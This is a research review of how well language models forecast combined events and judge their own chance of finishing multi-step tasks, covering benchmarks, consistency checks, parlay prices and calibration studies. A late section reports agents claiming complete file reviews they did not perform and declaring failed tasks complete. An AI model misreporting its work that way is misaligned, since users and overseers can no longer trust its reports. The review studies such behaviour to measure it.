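Low totals could mean that models gave "yes" too high a probability, as they would if they overrated combinations, or that their forecasts were right on average but too extreme. For example, if a model answers 0% or 100% at random about events that happen half the time, its average forecast is correct but its best weight is 0.5. The age of the models is also not the only difference between the groups. Claude Opus 4.1 is in the best pair of one group with a total of 0.78 and another with a total of 1.03, so a change in the questions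 may explain part of the gap. The ForecastBench evidence shows that the 2024 models were poor at forecasting combinations, but not that they were too optimistic about them.

### Have models caught up with superforecasters?

Models have become much better at forecasting since then. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the ForecastBench benchmark, reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that the accuracy of several systems was statistically indistinguishable from that of superforecasters. The leading system, from Cassi AI, searches for recent information and combines forecasts from several models. It was also the first system to rank above the superforecasters on market questions.

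The company Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, had already questioned such comparisons. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* uses standings from April 2026, when superforecasters still led on market questions by 80.3 to 75.8 on a scale where 100 is perfect foresight. Cassi's result has since overtaken that point, but three of its other objections still apply:

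- Superforecasters answered their questions in 2024 and models now answer different ones, so the comparison depends on a statistical adjustment for difficulty.
- Developers know which data the dataset questions come from and can prepare for them.
- Some models copy market prices. When GPT-4.5 received the market's forecasts, it submitted exactly the same number on 26 of 122 questions.

The Forecasting Research Institute accepts the first of these and planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. It also notes that failing to find a difference does not show that models are better.

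The more important limitation for compounding is that the comparison may not include combination questions. The institute and Good Judgment both describe a benchmark of dataset and market questions without mentioning combinations, so it is unclear whether these still count towards the rankings. Parity on single events would give models better numbers to combine, but it would not show that they combine them correctly.

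### Checking forecasts before the events happen

Scoring a forecast means waiting for the outcome, which can take years. To avoid that wait, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, asked models separately about related events and checked whether the answers were coherent, which they call "consistent". Three kinds of check apply directly to combined events.

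- The AND check requires the probability of "A and B" to lie within the Fréchet bounds set by the separate probabilities of A and B.
- The OR check requires the probability of "A or B" to be at least that of the more likely event and at most P(A) + P(B).
- The conditional check requires P(A), P(B given A) and P(A and B) to obey the chain rule. A longer version does the same for three events.

The conditional checks are the closest to a plan because they use the probability of each event given that the earlier ones have happened. They are also stricter than the AND check. If a model gives A a 60% chance, and B a 70% chance once A has happened, it must give "A and B" exactly 42% to pass. The AND check uses only the separate chances of A and B, so if those are 60% and 70%, any answer from 30% to 60% passes.

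No real forecaster gets these sums exactly right, so the researchers measured how serious each error was. Their main measure is the profit a trader could guarantee by betting against the forecasts. The forecaster's probabilities serve as prices, and the trader can move any price from f to a new value p. The trader then earns ln(p/f) if the event happens and ln((1 − p)/(1 − f)) if it doesn't, where a negative number is a loss.

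Suppose a model gives A a 50% chance and "A and B" a 60% chance, which breaks the conjunction rule. The trader moves both probabilities to about 55%.

| What happens | Profit on A | Profit on "A and B" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both A and B | 0.096 | −0.086 | 0.010 |
| A but not B | 0.096 | 0.117 | 0.213 |
| Not A | −0.106 | 0.117 | 0.010 |

The trader makes at least 0.010 whatever happens, and no other choice of prices would guarantee more. In general, if the model gives A probability a and "A and B" a higher probability c, the guaranteed profit is

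−2 ln(√(ac) + √((1 − a)(1 − c)))

The measure gives more weight to errors near 0% or 100%. If the model had given 1% and 11%, the gap would still be ten points, but the guaranteed profit would be 0.057. Paleka and colleagues count a set of forecasts as failing a check when the profit is 0.01 or more, which is about the profit in the earlier example.

They tested eight models from 2024, most of them both with and without written reasoning. The table shows how often o1-mini, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, failed each check. "Platform" questions came from Metaculus and Manifold, and a language model generated the "news" questions from articles. The last two columns show how strongly incoherence on each check correlated with worse Brier scores across forecasters.

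| Check | Failures, platform | Failures, news | Correlation, platform | Correlation, news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 24% | 23% | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| OR | 48% | 48% | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| Conditional, two events | 41% | 66% | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Conditional, three events | 30% | 54% | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| A and not-A sum to 100% | 58% | 52% | 0.60 | −0.36 |

The model failed the AND check least often, but that check allows a range of answers, so this is weak evidence that the model judged conjunctions well. The results also don't show whether it put "A and B" too high or too low, because the profit has no sign and a large error in either direction would fail the conditional check.

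The high correlations for the conditional checks are more useful, because they suggest that people could ask for conditional probabilities to compare forecasters on questions that will not resolve for years. Paleka and colleagues tested few forecasters, though, and better models tend to be both more coherent and more accurate. A model's error rate on a general knowledge test also correlated with its Brier score, at 0.55 for platform questions and 0.38 for news questions. Both figures are well below those for the two-event conditional check, so general ability probably doesn't fully explain the link between coherence and accuracy.

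### Does making forecasts coherent make them more accurate?

Paleka and colleagues tested whether making GPT-4o mini's forecasts more coherent would also make them more accurate. Their program asked the model several related questions, found the coherent prices that the trader would choose, and used those as the new forecasts. The new forecasts were more coherent on the checks that the program had used, but not reliably on others, and they were not reliably more accurate.

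*Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) uses an election example to show why making forecasts consistent can make one of them less accurate. A model gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least one point and a 50% chance of winning by at least five. This is impossible, because every win by at least five points is also a win by at least one. Changing both numbers to 45% makes them consistent. If the true chances are 50% and 40%, both forecasts improve. If they are 40% and 30%, the first forecast was already right and the change makes it wrong. The numbers alone aren't enough to tell which forecast to trust, but the reasoning behind them might be.

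Their method uses that reasoning in three stages. Claude Opus 4.7 first writes questions related to the original one: its opposite, a set of alternatives of which exactly one must happen, and a series of broader or narrower versions. GPT-5.1 then searches the web and gives a probability and an explanation for each question separately. Finally, a smaller model reads all the forecasts and explanations together and revises each probability. The researchers trained this model to be accurate and coherent without moving far from the original forecasts.

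They tested it on 1,587 ForecastBench questions published between May and July 2026, after the models that made and revised the forecasts had been trained. The Brier score fell from 0.152 to 0.138, a 9.3% improvement, and the measures of incoherence fell by 83% to 90%. The table compares this with other ways of revising the same forecasts. A "nesting error" means giving a narrower event a higher probability than a broader one that includes it.

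| Method | Change in Brier score | Change in nesting errors |
|---|---|---|
| Trained model reading forecasts and reasons | −9.3% | −83% |
| Average of ten separate forecasts | −6.6% | −53% |
| Nearest coherent numbers | −2.8% | −100% |
| Language model without the special training | +4.0% | −100% |

Making the forecasts coherent did little by itself to improve their accuracy, and one of the two methods that achieved perfect coherence made them less accurate. When Yuan and colleagues removed the reasons from their method, its improvement shrank from 9.3% to 2.7%, so most of the benefit seems to come from combining evidence that GPT-5.1 had found while answering different questions. Averaging ten forecasts of the same question, without using any related questions, achieved about two thirds of the full improvement.

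The original forecasts from GPT-5.1, a fairly recent model, were also incoherent when it answered questions separately. Its probabilities for sets of alternatives of which exactly one must happen should have added up to 100%, but the totals had a mean squared error of 0.224, equivalent to a typical error of about 47 percentage points. GPT-5's totals were almost perfect in the test about US states described earlier, where it could see its last seven answers. The questions and prompts also differed, so memory may not be the only reason for the difference. Still, the result suggests that an agent should estimate the parts of a plan together rather than in separate calls.

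The method does not directly test conjunctions. Its nested questions impose the same kind of limit as the conjunction rule, but none of the three types of related question requires the model to multiply probabilities correctly.

### What a betting market charges for combinations

Real-money bets on combined events offer another way to look for overrating. Kalshi is a US exchange where a contract pays $1 if an event happens, so traders often read a price of 60 cents as a 60% chance. It also sells parlays, which are single bets that pay only if every one of several events happens. *Prices, Probabilities, and Parlays* (Moshrefi, 2026) compared the price of each of 12,639 sports parlays with the product of its parts' prices. Each part of a parlay was a different game, so the outcomes should have been close to independent. The comparison used only periods when the prices of single games matched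 how often teams won.

| Events in the parlay | Median price divided by product |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.99 |
| 3 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 1.01 |
| 8 | 1.07 |
| 10 | 1.22 |
| 11 | 1.31 |

The longest parlays cost much more than they should, although the last figures rest on fewer than 70 trades each. This looks like the mistake Bar-Hillel found with marbles, where people overrated the chance of succeeding many times in a row. But the error is too small for cruder explanations, such as averaging the probabilities. Eleven events with a 70% chance each have a joint probability of 2.0%, so a price 31% too high would be 2.6 cents for a $1 payout. Someone who averaged the probabilities would pay 70 cents.

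A seller's markup could produce the same pattern. Adding 0.6 cents to a fair price of 2.0 cents raises it by about 30%, but adding the same amount to a two-event parlay worth 49 cents raises its price by only about 1%. Moshrefi favours this explanation, partly because parlay prices exceeded win rates by a roughly similar amount across the price range. Parlays priced at 30 cents won about 24% of the time, and those priced at 40 cents won about 30% of the time. These gaps are larger than would be expected from the table, since parlays at such prices probably have few parts. The data cover only 15 days, and many of the parlays must have included the same games, so a few upsets could have lowered the win rates.

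The way Kalshi sells parlays also suggests that the seller is a source of pricing errors. *ParlayMarket* (Rana, Nadkarni and colleagues, 2026) explains that a buyer names a combination and professional dealers reply with a price. Among markets of similar size, the average gap between buying and selling prices was 11.9 cents for combinations and 5.1 cents for single events. Some quotes broke the conjunction rule by pricing a combination above one of its parts. A person who believed those probabilities would be committing the conjunction fallacy, but dealers can produce such quotes without believing them if they set each price separately and add a margin.

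Buyers who pay the markup may overrate their chances, or they may know that the price is poor and enjoy a small chance of a large win. Moshrefi acknowledges that her data can't separate these explanations. The evidence fits a markup better than a large error in buyers' beliefs, but buyers of long parlays may still overrate their chances modestly. Whatever the cause, a model that copied these prices, as GPT-4.5 copied the prices of single events, would overrate long combinations even if it made no mistake in combining probabilities itself.

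## Do agents know how likely they are to finish a whole task?

An agent's forecast of its own success tests how well it judges its own abilities, which the forecasting questions don't. It is also the most direct evidence on compounding, because the agent is estimating the joint probability of success. But the agent could misjudge the individual steps or combine their probabilities wrongly, and a bad forecast could come from either.

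### Forecasts before and after the work

Kaddour and colleagues picked 100 random tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of software problems. Solutions change an average of 107 lines of code across four files. GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 each attempted every task, in runs of up to about 15 minutes.

The researchers asked a separate agent, built on the same model as the one doing the work, to estimate the probability of success. Before the work, this second agent could read the task and the code but could not run or change anything. Afterwards, it could see the finished patch (the proposed change to the code) and look around the changed code, but it could not see the test results. The study therefore measures how well a model predicts the success of agents built on it.

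| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Mean estimate before the work | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| Mean estimate after the work | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| AUROC before | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| AUROC after | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| Brier score before | 0.33 | 0.77 | 0.34 |
| Brier score after | 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.36 |

All three models predicted success on most tasks but failed most of them. Answering 50% every time would have given a Brier score of 0.25, better than any score in the table. The models also overestimated their chances more often than they underestimated them. Across all the ways of asking, 62% of the estimates for failed attempts were 70% or higher, while 11% of the estimates for successful attempts were below 30%.

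The evidence on discrimination is weaker, because each model had only 22 to 35 successes. After the work, GPT's AUROC was 0.58 (95% interval 0.46 to 0.70) and Claude's was 0.55 (0.42 to 0.67). Both intervals include chance (0.5), but they also include values that would indicate a modest ability to tell good patches from bad ones. All three models discriminated slightly better before the work than after it, although they had less information then. None of those differences is statistically significant on its own.

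Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch distracts the model from the difficulty of the task. In one task, an agent had to add a dark-mode option to the web browser qutebrowser. Before the attempt, the second agent put the chance of success at 45%, because the exact name of a setting would be hard to know without looking it up. After seeing the patch, it raised its estimate to 82% because the logic seemed sound. The patch failed. Sound logic was weak evidence of success in this case because the name could still have been wrong.

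This example is not typical. On average, seeing the patch raised GPT's estimate by only three points, and it lowered Claude's by three and Gemini's by 22. The average estimate was already far too high before there was a patch. Asking the second agent to look for bugs lowered its estimates, but they were still too high on average.

Favouring their own work cannot explain why both GPT and Gemini were overconfident about their patches. The researchers had the two models judge each other's patches on 25 tasks. GPT rated its own patches higher than Gemini's (74% versus 51%), but Gemini also rated GPT's patches higher than its own (91% versus 72%).

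Agreement between models is not very reassuring either. Before work began, all three models made the same prediction (success or failure) on 87% of tasks, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right. They agreed mainly because they almost always predicted success.

Models can also be overconfident about tasks that involve no long plan. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked Llama, GPT and Claude models to predict their success on 1,140 short, single-answer Python tasks. They turned off hidden reasoning so that the models couldn't solve a task before making a prediction. Every model was overconfident, though most could tell easier tasks from harder ones better than chance.

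Within the Claude family, more capable models were less overconfident and tended to discriminate better. The GPT and Llama models showed no such trend, and several of them discriminated better than most of the Claude models. A high forecast for a long task doesn't by itself show that a model has failed to compound uncertainty, since the model may have overrated its chances on each part.

### Does confidence become more accurate during the work?

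If an agent's estimates of its chance of finishing are correct throughout a task, their average over all runs should stay the same. In the earlier twenty-step plan, that chance is 36% at the start. After ten steps, the 60% of runs without a failure have a 60% chance of finishing and the other 40% have no chance, so the average is still 36%. Confidence should rise in some runs and fall in others, but if the average changes, the estimates must have been wrong at some point.

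Kaddour and colleagues also showed the second agent a quarter, half and three quarters of each run. The average estimates moved a great deal.

| | Tasks completed | After 25% of the run | After 50% | After 75% | Finished patch only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 67% | 63% | 47% | 73% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 87% | 80% | 67% | 77% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 58% | 37% | 17% | 61% |

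As their confidence fell, GPT's and Gemini's estimates moved closer to their true success rates, and Claude went from far too confident to slightly underconfident. But confidence remained a poor guide to which runs would fail. Average confidence in successful runs stayed within five points of average confidence in failed runs. Claude's confidence fell more in runs that succeeded (46 points) than in runs that failed (38 points). Gemini's AUROC did rise from 0.49 to 0.64, although that figure rests on only 22 successes.

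Barkan and colleagues found the opposite trend in some Claude models. They tested five OpenAI and five Claude models on 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, an older set of software problems. Some of the ten were the same model with different reasoning settings. Each agent could make up to 70 tool calls and, after each one, had to estimate its chance of eventually succeeding. All ten were overconfident, and the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. Only GPT-4o, the weakest model in the test, became much less overconfident.

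The Sonnet models' discrimination improved at first and then fell below its starting level. Their confidence rose quickly on tasks they went on to solve, but it also gradually rose on tasks they would fail, which closed the gap between the two. Several of them discriminated better again when the researchers asked them to reflect on their submitted answer. Of the ten models, only GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o1 and GPT-5.1 with reasoning turned off discriminated significantly better at the end than after the first tool call. Reasoning models did no better than the others.

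The two studies differ in several ways that could explain why confidence fell in one and rose in the other.

| | Kaddour and colleagues | Barkan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Who estimated | a second agent, shown the run so far | the agent doing the work |
| When | at three points in the run | after every tool call |
| What the prompt asked | whether the approach was sound, whether there were signs of confusion, and the chance of success | the chance of success within the limit on tool calls |
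| Tasks | SWE-bench Pro | SWE-bench Verified |
| Claude models | Opus 4.5 | Sonnet models, including 3.7 and 4.5 |
| Claude's confidence | fell | rose |

The prompt and the observer's point of view are the most likely causes. A fresh observer told to look for confusion will probably find some in an unfinished run, which is full of failed commands and abandoned ideas. The agent doing the work may treat the same events as progress. In Kaddour and colleagues' study, what the observer saw made a large difference. Claude's average estimate was 17% when it saw three quarters of each run and 61% when it saw only the finished patch. Harder tasks could also have produced more visible trouble. Neither study varied these factors separately. Separating them would require questioning the working agent and a fresh observer at the same points in the same runs.

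How well an agent judges its chances of success can depend on when it is asked. *Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested five open models on three sets of hard questions that an agent answers by searching the web. The agents stated their confidence with every tool call. Halfway through, their mean confidence was 77%, but only 31% of the runs ended in a correct answer. At the end, mean confidence was still 65%. Discrimination, or how well confidence separates correct runs from incorrect ones, improved much more than calibration. The average AUROC rose from about 0.60 halfway through to 0.85 at the end.

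The researchers attribute the late improvement to how often agents change direction. On BrowseComp, one of the three sets, agents explicitly changed approach at least once in 87% of runs, with an average of 8.5 changes per run. An agent's confidence in a search it later abandons is a poor predictor of whether its final answer will be correct. On command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench, where agents changed direction less often, three of the models already had AUROCs between 0.66 and 0.78 at the halfway point.

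These figures are well above most of those in Kaddour and colleagues' study, so not all agents, or even all coding agents, have near-chance discrimination. The evidence available to the agent may explain part of the difference. An agent that finds a web page matching every clue in a question has good reason to be confident, while a patch can look right and still fail tests that the agent never sees. An agent can also achieve a high AUROC by recognising which tasks are hard, even if it can't tell how a particular run is going.

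Feedback during the work does not guarantee better forecasts either. In *The Little Scientist* (2026), agents wrote algorithms and predicted a range for each algorithm's score before testing it. Depending on the setup, between 32% and 61% of scores fell within the predicted range. In four of the five setups, most of the scores outside the range were below it. The agents could see their past predictions, but their calibration never improved during a run.

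### Testing calibration at every step

An agent that estimates its chance of success after every step makes many forecasts of the same outcome. Lin and colleagues propose scoring these forecasts with trajectory-checkpoint expected calibration error (TC-ECE). The method treats each step as a checkpoint and pairs the probability stated there with the run's final result, so nobody has to grade individual steps. It then pools the pairs from all runs and calculates ECE in the usual way.

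However, pooling can hide large errors. In one of their tests, an agent built on Qwen2.5-32B answered 300 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several documents. It could take up to six steps per question and made 954 estimates. Its average estimate was 17 points too low at the first step and 32 points too high at the sixth, yet its TC-ECE was 0.125, which looks moderate. ECE puts estimates of 70% from early and late in a run in the same group, so early ones that are too low and late ones that are too high can cancel out.

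Lin and colleagues therefore also report the signed gap at each stage, which is the average stated probability minus the success rate of the runs that reached that stage. They measured it for four combinations of model and task, including ALFWorld's simulated household tasks.

| | Success rate | Gap at early steps | Gap at late steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, Qwen2.5-32B | 66% | −10 points | +29 points |
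| HotpotQA, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72% | +25 points | +61 points |
| ALFWorld, Qwen3.5-9B | 51% | −12 points | +42 points |
| ALFWorld, Llama-3.1-8B | 32% | +30 points | +83 points |

The agents were overconfident late in the run in all four cases, although Gemini's late figure comes from only 13 estimates. One reason is that runs still going at a late step are mostly failures. On HotpotQA, Qwen succeeded in 77% of the runs that ended after three steps, but in only two of the 15 that reached the six-step limit. An agent should therefore lower its estimate simply because it hasn't finished. But Llama's gaps imply that its average estimate rose from about 60% during the first ten steps to at least 83% during the last ten.

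Lin and colleagues fitted a formula that predicts success from the step number alone, then compared its predictions with the probabilities the agents stated. The formula provides a simple standard for judging whether an agent's estimates are worth using.

| | Brier score, stated | Brier score, step number | AUROC, stated | AUROC, step number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, Qwen2.5-32B | 0.251 | 0.228 | 0.59 | 0.56 |
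| ALFWorld, Qwen3.5-9B | 0.300 | 0.168 | 0.53 | 0.76 |
| ALFWorld, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.595 | 0.089 | 0.29 | 0.77 |

On HotpotQA, the differences for Qwen were small and could be due to chance. On ALFWorld, the step number was clearly better on both measures. Gemini's stated probabilities separated successes from failures better than the step number did, but they were much worse calibrated. So an agent's stated confidence sometimes adds information that the step number lacks, but nobody can assume this without testing it on the specific task.

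The formula had an advantage over the agents because it was built from the outcomes of other runs on the same tasks. The comparison is therefore a poor test of how well agents reason about their chances. It is still a fair test of whether to rely on their estimates, since anyone with records of past runs could build the same formula.

Llama's AUROC of 0.29 means its estimates were usually lower in successful runs than in failed ones. But the comparison mixes estimates from different steps. Failed runs contribute most of the late estimates, and Llama's confidence rose as runs went on, so its AUROC could fall below 0.5 even if Llama ranked the runs correctly at each step.

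### Do models share the planning fallacy?

An agent that greatly overestimates its chance of success seems to resemble a person who expects a project to go smoothly. Psychologists call this human tendency the planning fallacy, and they usually measure it in time rather than in chances of success. In 1994, Roger Buehler, Dale Griffin and Michael Ross studied why people underestimate how long their own tasks will take. If models learned this habit from human writing, they should also underestimate their own running time.

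Some models overestimate how long a task will take them, and others underestimate it. In *Can LLMs Perceive Time?*, Garikaparthi (2026) asked four models how many seconds they would need for each of 68 tasks, such as writing a short program or a summary. The tasks took between 1 and 90 seconds. GPT-5's median estimate was 6.1 times the actual time, and GPT-4o's was 3.6 times. Two small open models underestimated, with medians of 0.55 times the actual time for OLMo3-7B and 0.78 times for Qwen3-8B. On six longer tasks with tools, estimates were off by a factor of five to ten.

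Garikaparthi's explanation is that models have read how long tasks take people but have no information about their own speed, which depends on hardware and network delays. GPT-5 also seemed to judge time by how difficult a task sounded. It identified the slower task in only two of the 11 pairs where the task labelled harder was quicker.

Newer agents still tend to overestimate, though often by much less. In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) asked three agents to forecast their running time on 222 tasks, then timed them in separate runs without a time limit.

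| | Forecasts that were too high | Typical ratio of forecast to actual time | Median forecast | Median actual time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 63% | 1.3 | 15 minutes | 13 minutes |
| GPT-6 Astra | 66% | 1.4 | 15 minutes | 10 minutes |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83% | 3 | 15 minutes | 6 minutes |

In a preliminary test, Claude Fable 5 gave time estimates about four times longer for a skilled professional than for itself, and GPT-5.6 Sol gave estimates about three times longer, so these agents don't simply report human times.

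The results differ when agents forecast how much work is left. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) recorded agents' runs, replayed them up to each turn, and asked the same model how much more it would need to finish. The model answered mostly in tokens for puzzles, web searches and software repairs, and in money, time and storage space for a simulated warehouse. It could give a range or declare the task impossible.

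In all four settings, all five models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, underestimated what they still needed more often than they overestimated it, as people do in the planning fallacy. The models were also slow to recognise failure. In runs that eventually failed, they still judged the task feasible more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget.

An agent can overestimate how long a task will take while underestimating how much work it involves. Suppose it expects ten steps of one minute each, but the task takes thirty steps of ten seconds each. It forecasts ten minutes and finishes in five, so its time estimate is twice the actual time even though it expected only a third of the steps. Running time is therefore a poor test of whether an agent is too optimistic about its plan. Its estimates of remaining work and of success are better tests, and both suggest an optimistic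 bias like the one people have.

That does not mean the cause is the same, or that people would do better on these tasks. Barkan and colleagues did not compare the models with people because it would have cost too much. They cite an experiment with trivia questions and hand-drawn pictures in which models discriminated about as well as people or better.

### Do the results hold for newer models?

The success rates in Kaddour and colleagues' study are already out of date. The three earlier models completed 22% to 35% of tasks on SWE-bench Pro, while Claude Fable 5 scored 80.3%, according to jc-aiwiki's *claude fable 5 mythos 5*, a secondary source citing Anthropic's documentation. Gemini 3 Pro predicted a 77% success rate after doing the work. An agent that made the same prediction but succeeded 80% of the time would be slightly underconfident. Overconfidence can therefore disappear from a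 benchmark because agents have become better at the tasks, even if they are no better at judging themselves.

Success rates are low again on harder tasks. In *sudo L7* (2026), a benchmark of demanding engineering work, Claude Fable 5.2 passed 52% of its attempts, GPT-6.1 Sol 34% and GPT-6 Astra 31%. The study did not ask the agents to predict their success.

In *Blind Spots*, Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026) asked three newer open models for their chance of success on command-line tasks before starting, then ran each task 32 times. Each forecast below is the model's success rate plus the overconfidence the paper reports for it.

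| | Easier set: success | Easier set: forecast | Harder set: success | Harder set: forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 42% | 80% | 22% | 63% |
| Tmax-9B | 55% | 77% | 32% | 56% |
| GLM-5.2 | 73% | 86% | 62% | 77% |

All three models were overconfident on both sets. GLM-5.2, one of the strongest open models, was overconfident by 13 to 15 points, and the two small models by at least 22. On the easier set, the three models' forecasts were within nine points of each other, although their success rates differed by 31. Most of GLM's advantage in calibration there came from succeeding more often. On one task, GLM and Qwen both predicted an 88% chance of success, but GLM succeeded in 26 of its 32 attempts and Qwen in none.

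The models' forecasts dropped by 9 to 21 points on the harder set, almost as much as their success rates did. The forecasts seem to have reflected the difficulty of a task much more accurately than the models' own ability to do it.

Evidence on the newest proprietary models is less direct, because it comes from what they report after working, not from stated probabilities. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked 12 models to review sets of files. In 68% of runs, the agent did not open every file, and in just over half of those runs it explicitly claimed a complete review. Claude Fable 5 did so in 39 of its 53 incomplete runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 34 of 59. Each agent could see which files it had opened, so these claims may reflect careless or misleading reporting more than a mistaken belief about success.

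Other false reports look more like the overconfidence in the dark-mode example, where the agent treated a reassuring partial result as evidence about the whole task. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that had to add drop-down menus to a web page. It changed one form, checked that the software still built, and reported that all the changes were in place. Other controls on the same page still used text boxes. Overstated success made up 69% of the false claims the researchers collected.

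An agent's claim that it has finished can be just as misleading. *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026) tested agents on websites altered to make tasks harder. Four of the six agents that worked from page text declared the task complete in at least 99% of runs, and 54% to 85% of those runs had failed. Claude Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 were more willing to stop without claiming success. They declared completion in only about 65% of runs, but 55% and 58% of those runs had failed, so their claims were hardly more reliable.

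Current agents are therefore probably still overconfident on tasks they often fail, but we can't tell by how much from the older figures, because none of these studies asked Claude Fable 5.2 or the GPT-6 models for the probability that they would complete a task. Correcting such an agent's forecasts requires its own success rate on tasks of similar difficulty. Subtracting 38 points suits GPT-5.2-Codex on SWE-bench Pro, but would make the forecasts of an agent that succeeds 80% of the time far too pessimistic.

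## Does the error lie in the steps or in combining them?

An agent that rates a plan's chances too highly may have made any of four mistakes:

- It overrates the individual steps.
- It does not combine the probabilities of the steps.
- It misjudges how far the steps depend on one another, or how often it will recover from a failure.
- It never considers the steps and relies on an overall impression of the task.

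Each calls for a different remedy. Feedback on single steps would help an agent that overrates them, but not one that ignores them.

### A plan of ten steps

Suppose an agent estimates a 95% chance of success for each of ten independent steps and 85% for the whole plan. Each step actually succeeds 90% of the time, so the plan succeeds in 35% of runs (0.9¹⁰) and the agent's estimate for the plan is 50 points too high. Multiplying the agent's own step estimates gives 60% (0.95¹⁰). About 25 points of the error therefore come from combining the step estimates incorrectly (85 − 60), and about 25 come from overestimating the steps (60 − 35).

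These shares don't show how much each correction would help alone. Suppose the agent got 85% by subtracting ten percentage points from its step estimate. Learning that each step succeeds 90% of the time would lower its plan estimate only to 80%. Learning to multiply would lower it to 60%, and learning both would lower it to 35%. If the agent had instead estimated the plan without considering the steps, its estimate would stay at 85% whatever it learned about them.

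The share of the error from each source also depends on the length of the plan. With fifty such steps, the agent's step estimates multiply to 8%, and the true chance of success is 0.5%. If the agent still stated 85% for the plan, combining would account for 77 percentage points of the error and the steps for 7.

Now suppose the ten-step plan succeeds in 45% of runs, although each step still succeeds 90% of the time. The error shrinks to 40 points, or 25 + 25 − 10. The extra successes could come from positive dependence between steps, which concentrates the failures in fewer runs, or from recovery, in which the agent reaches the goal despite a failed step. Counting the runs in which every step succeeded would distinguish the two. Dependence explains the extra successes if that count is 45% of runs, while a count of 35% means the agent recovered from a failed step in another 10%.

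Dependence between steps also affects what counts as a mistake in combining them. If an agent gives each of ten steps a 95% chance of success, the Fréchet bounds allow any estimate for the whole plan from 50% to 95%, so 85% is coherent. But an estimate of 85% assumes that dependence adds 25 points to the product of the agent's step estimates, which is about 60%. In this example, dependence added only 10 points to the product of the true rates.

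### The formal version

Lin and colleagues express part of this diagnosis as an equation. Let C be the product of the agent's stated step confidences, P the product of the true step success rates, and R the probability that every step succeeds. Then

C − R = (C − P) − (R − P)

The term C − P compares stated confidence with true success rates, and R − P is the effect of dependence. In the example with 45% success, C − R is 60 − 45 = 15 points, made up of 25 − 10. The equation leaves out the agent's direct estimate for the plan. Calling that estimate S adds a term for combining:

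S − R = (S − C) + (C − P) − (R − P)

With the same numbers, 40 = 25 + 25 − 10.

If steps tend to succeed together, R − P is positive. Subtracting it reduces the overestimate, so positive dependence cannot explain a plan estimate that is far too high.

In the chains of four maths questions described earlier, when the questions shared a context, the product of the model's stated confidences averaged 84.0%, the product of its true accuracies was 37.2%, and the model got 42.0% of chains fully right. Overconfidence in individual steps therefore added 46.8 points to the error, and dependence between steps removed 4.8. Lin and colleagues did not ask the model for its confidence in a whole chain, so S − C cannot be calculated from this experiment.

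C − P can be positive even when an agent does not overrate its steps. Suppose half of its ten-step plans have steps that never fail, the other half have steps that succeed 80% of the time, and the agent knows which is which. Its average step confidence is 90%, which is correct, and P is 35%. The average of its products and its real success rate are both 55%, halfway between 100% for the first kind of plan and 11% for the second. Both terms are 20 points and they cancel. Researchers therefore need to check the step estimates themselves to show that an agent overrates its steps.

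### Experiments that asked about the parts and the whole

Theron (2026), in *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor*, asked four open models to solve maths problems. After every step, each model was asked to state, as percentages, its confidence in that step and its confidence that every step so far was correct. For each model, Theron analysed problems that it solved only some of the time. Theron used Claude Opus 5.5 to find the first error in each attempt, and a human reader agreed with Claude on 28 of 30 attempts in a blind check.

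| At the first error | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | Phi-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence in that step | 95.3% | 97.6% | 99.3% | 99.9% |
| Confidence in all steps so far | 95.1% | 97.2% | 99.2% | 99.9% |
| Excess of the second figure over the product of the step confidences | 9.2 points | 1.7 points | 0.6 points | 0.7 points |

The two confidence figures are almost identical, and Theron concludes that the models repeated their confidence in the latest step without including uncertainty from earlier steps. This had little effect here because the step confidences were so high and the errors came early. The product of Qwen's step confidences was still about 86%, roughly what three steps at 95% would give. If Qwen did the same over twenty steps at 95%, its estimate would exceed the product by more than 50 points.

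The steps were a much larger source of error. Every attempt in the table already contained a mistake, so the correct figure for "all steps so far" was zero. Looking only at failed attempts exaggerates overconfidence, but the models were almost as confident in those attempts as in the ones without mistakes, where their confidence averaged between 95.5% and 100%. Only 36% to 60% of the attempts Theron analysed were without mistakes.

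These are small models working without tools, and they judged steps they had already written. *Confidence Reasoning Graphs* (King, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues, 2026) also tested judgments made after the work was done, but of agents' runs. The open model Qwen3.8-27B read the record of a run, broke the claim "the agent succeeded" into smaller claims, and gathered evidence for each. In one version, it then stated a single probability of success. In the other, it rated each claim in a separate call, and a program multiplied the ratings. On 495 runs, expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.35 with the single probability and 0.10 with multiplication.

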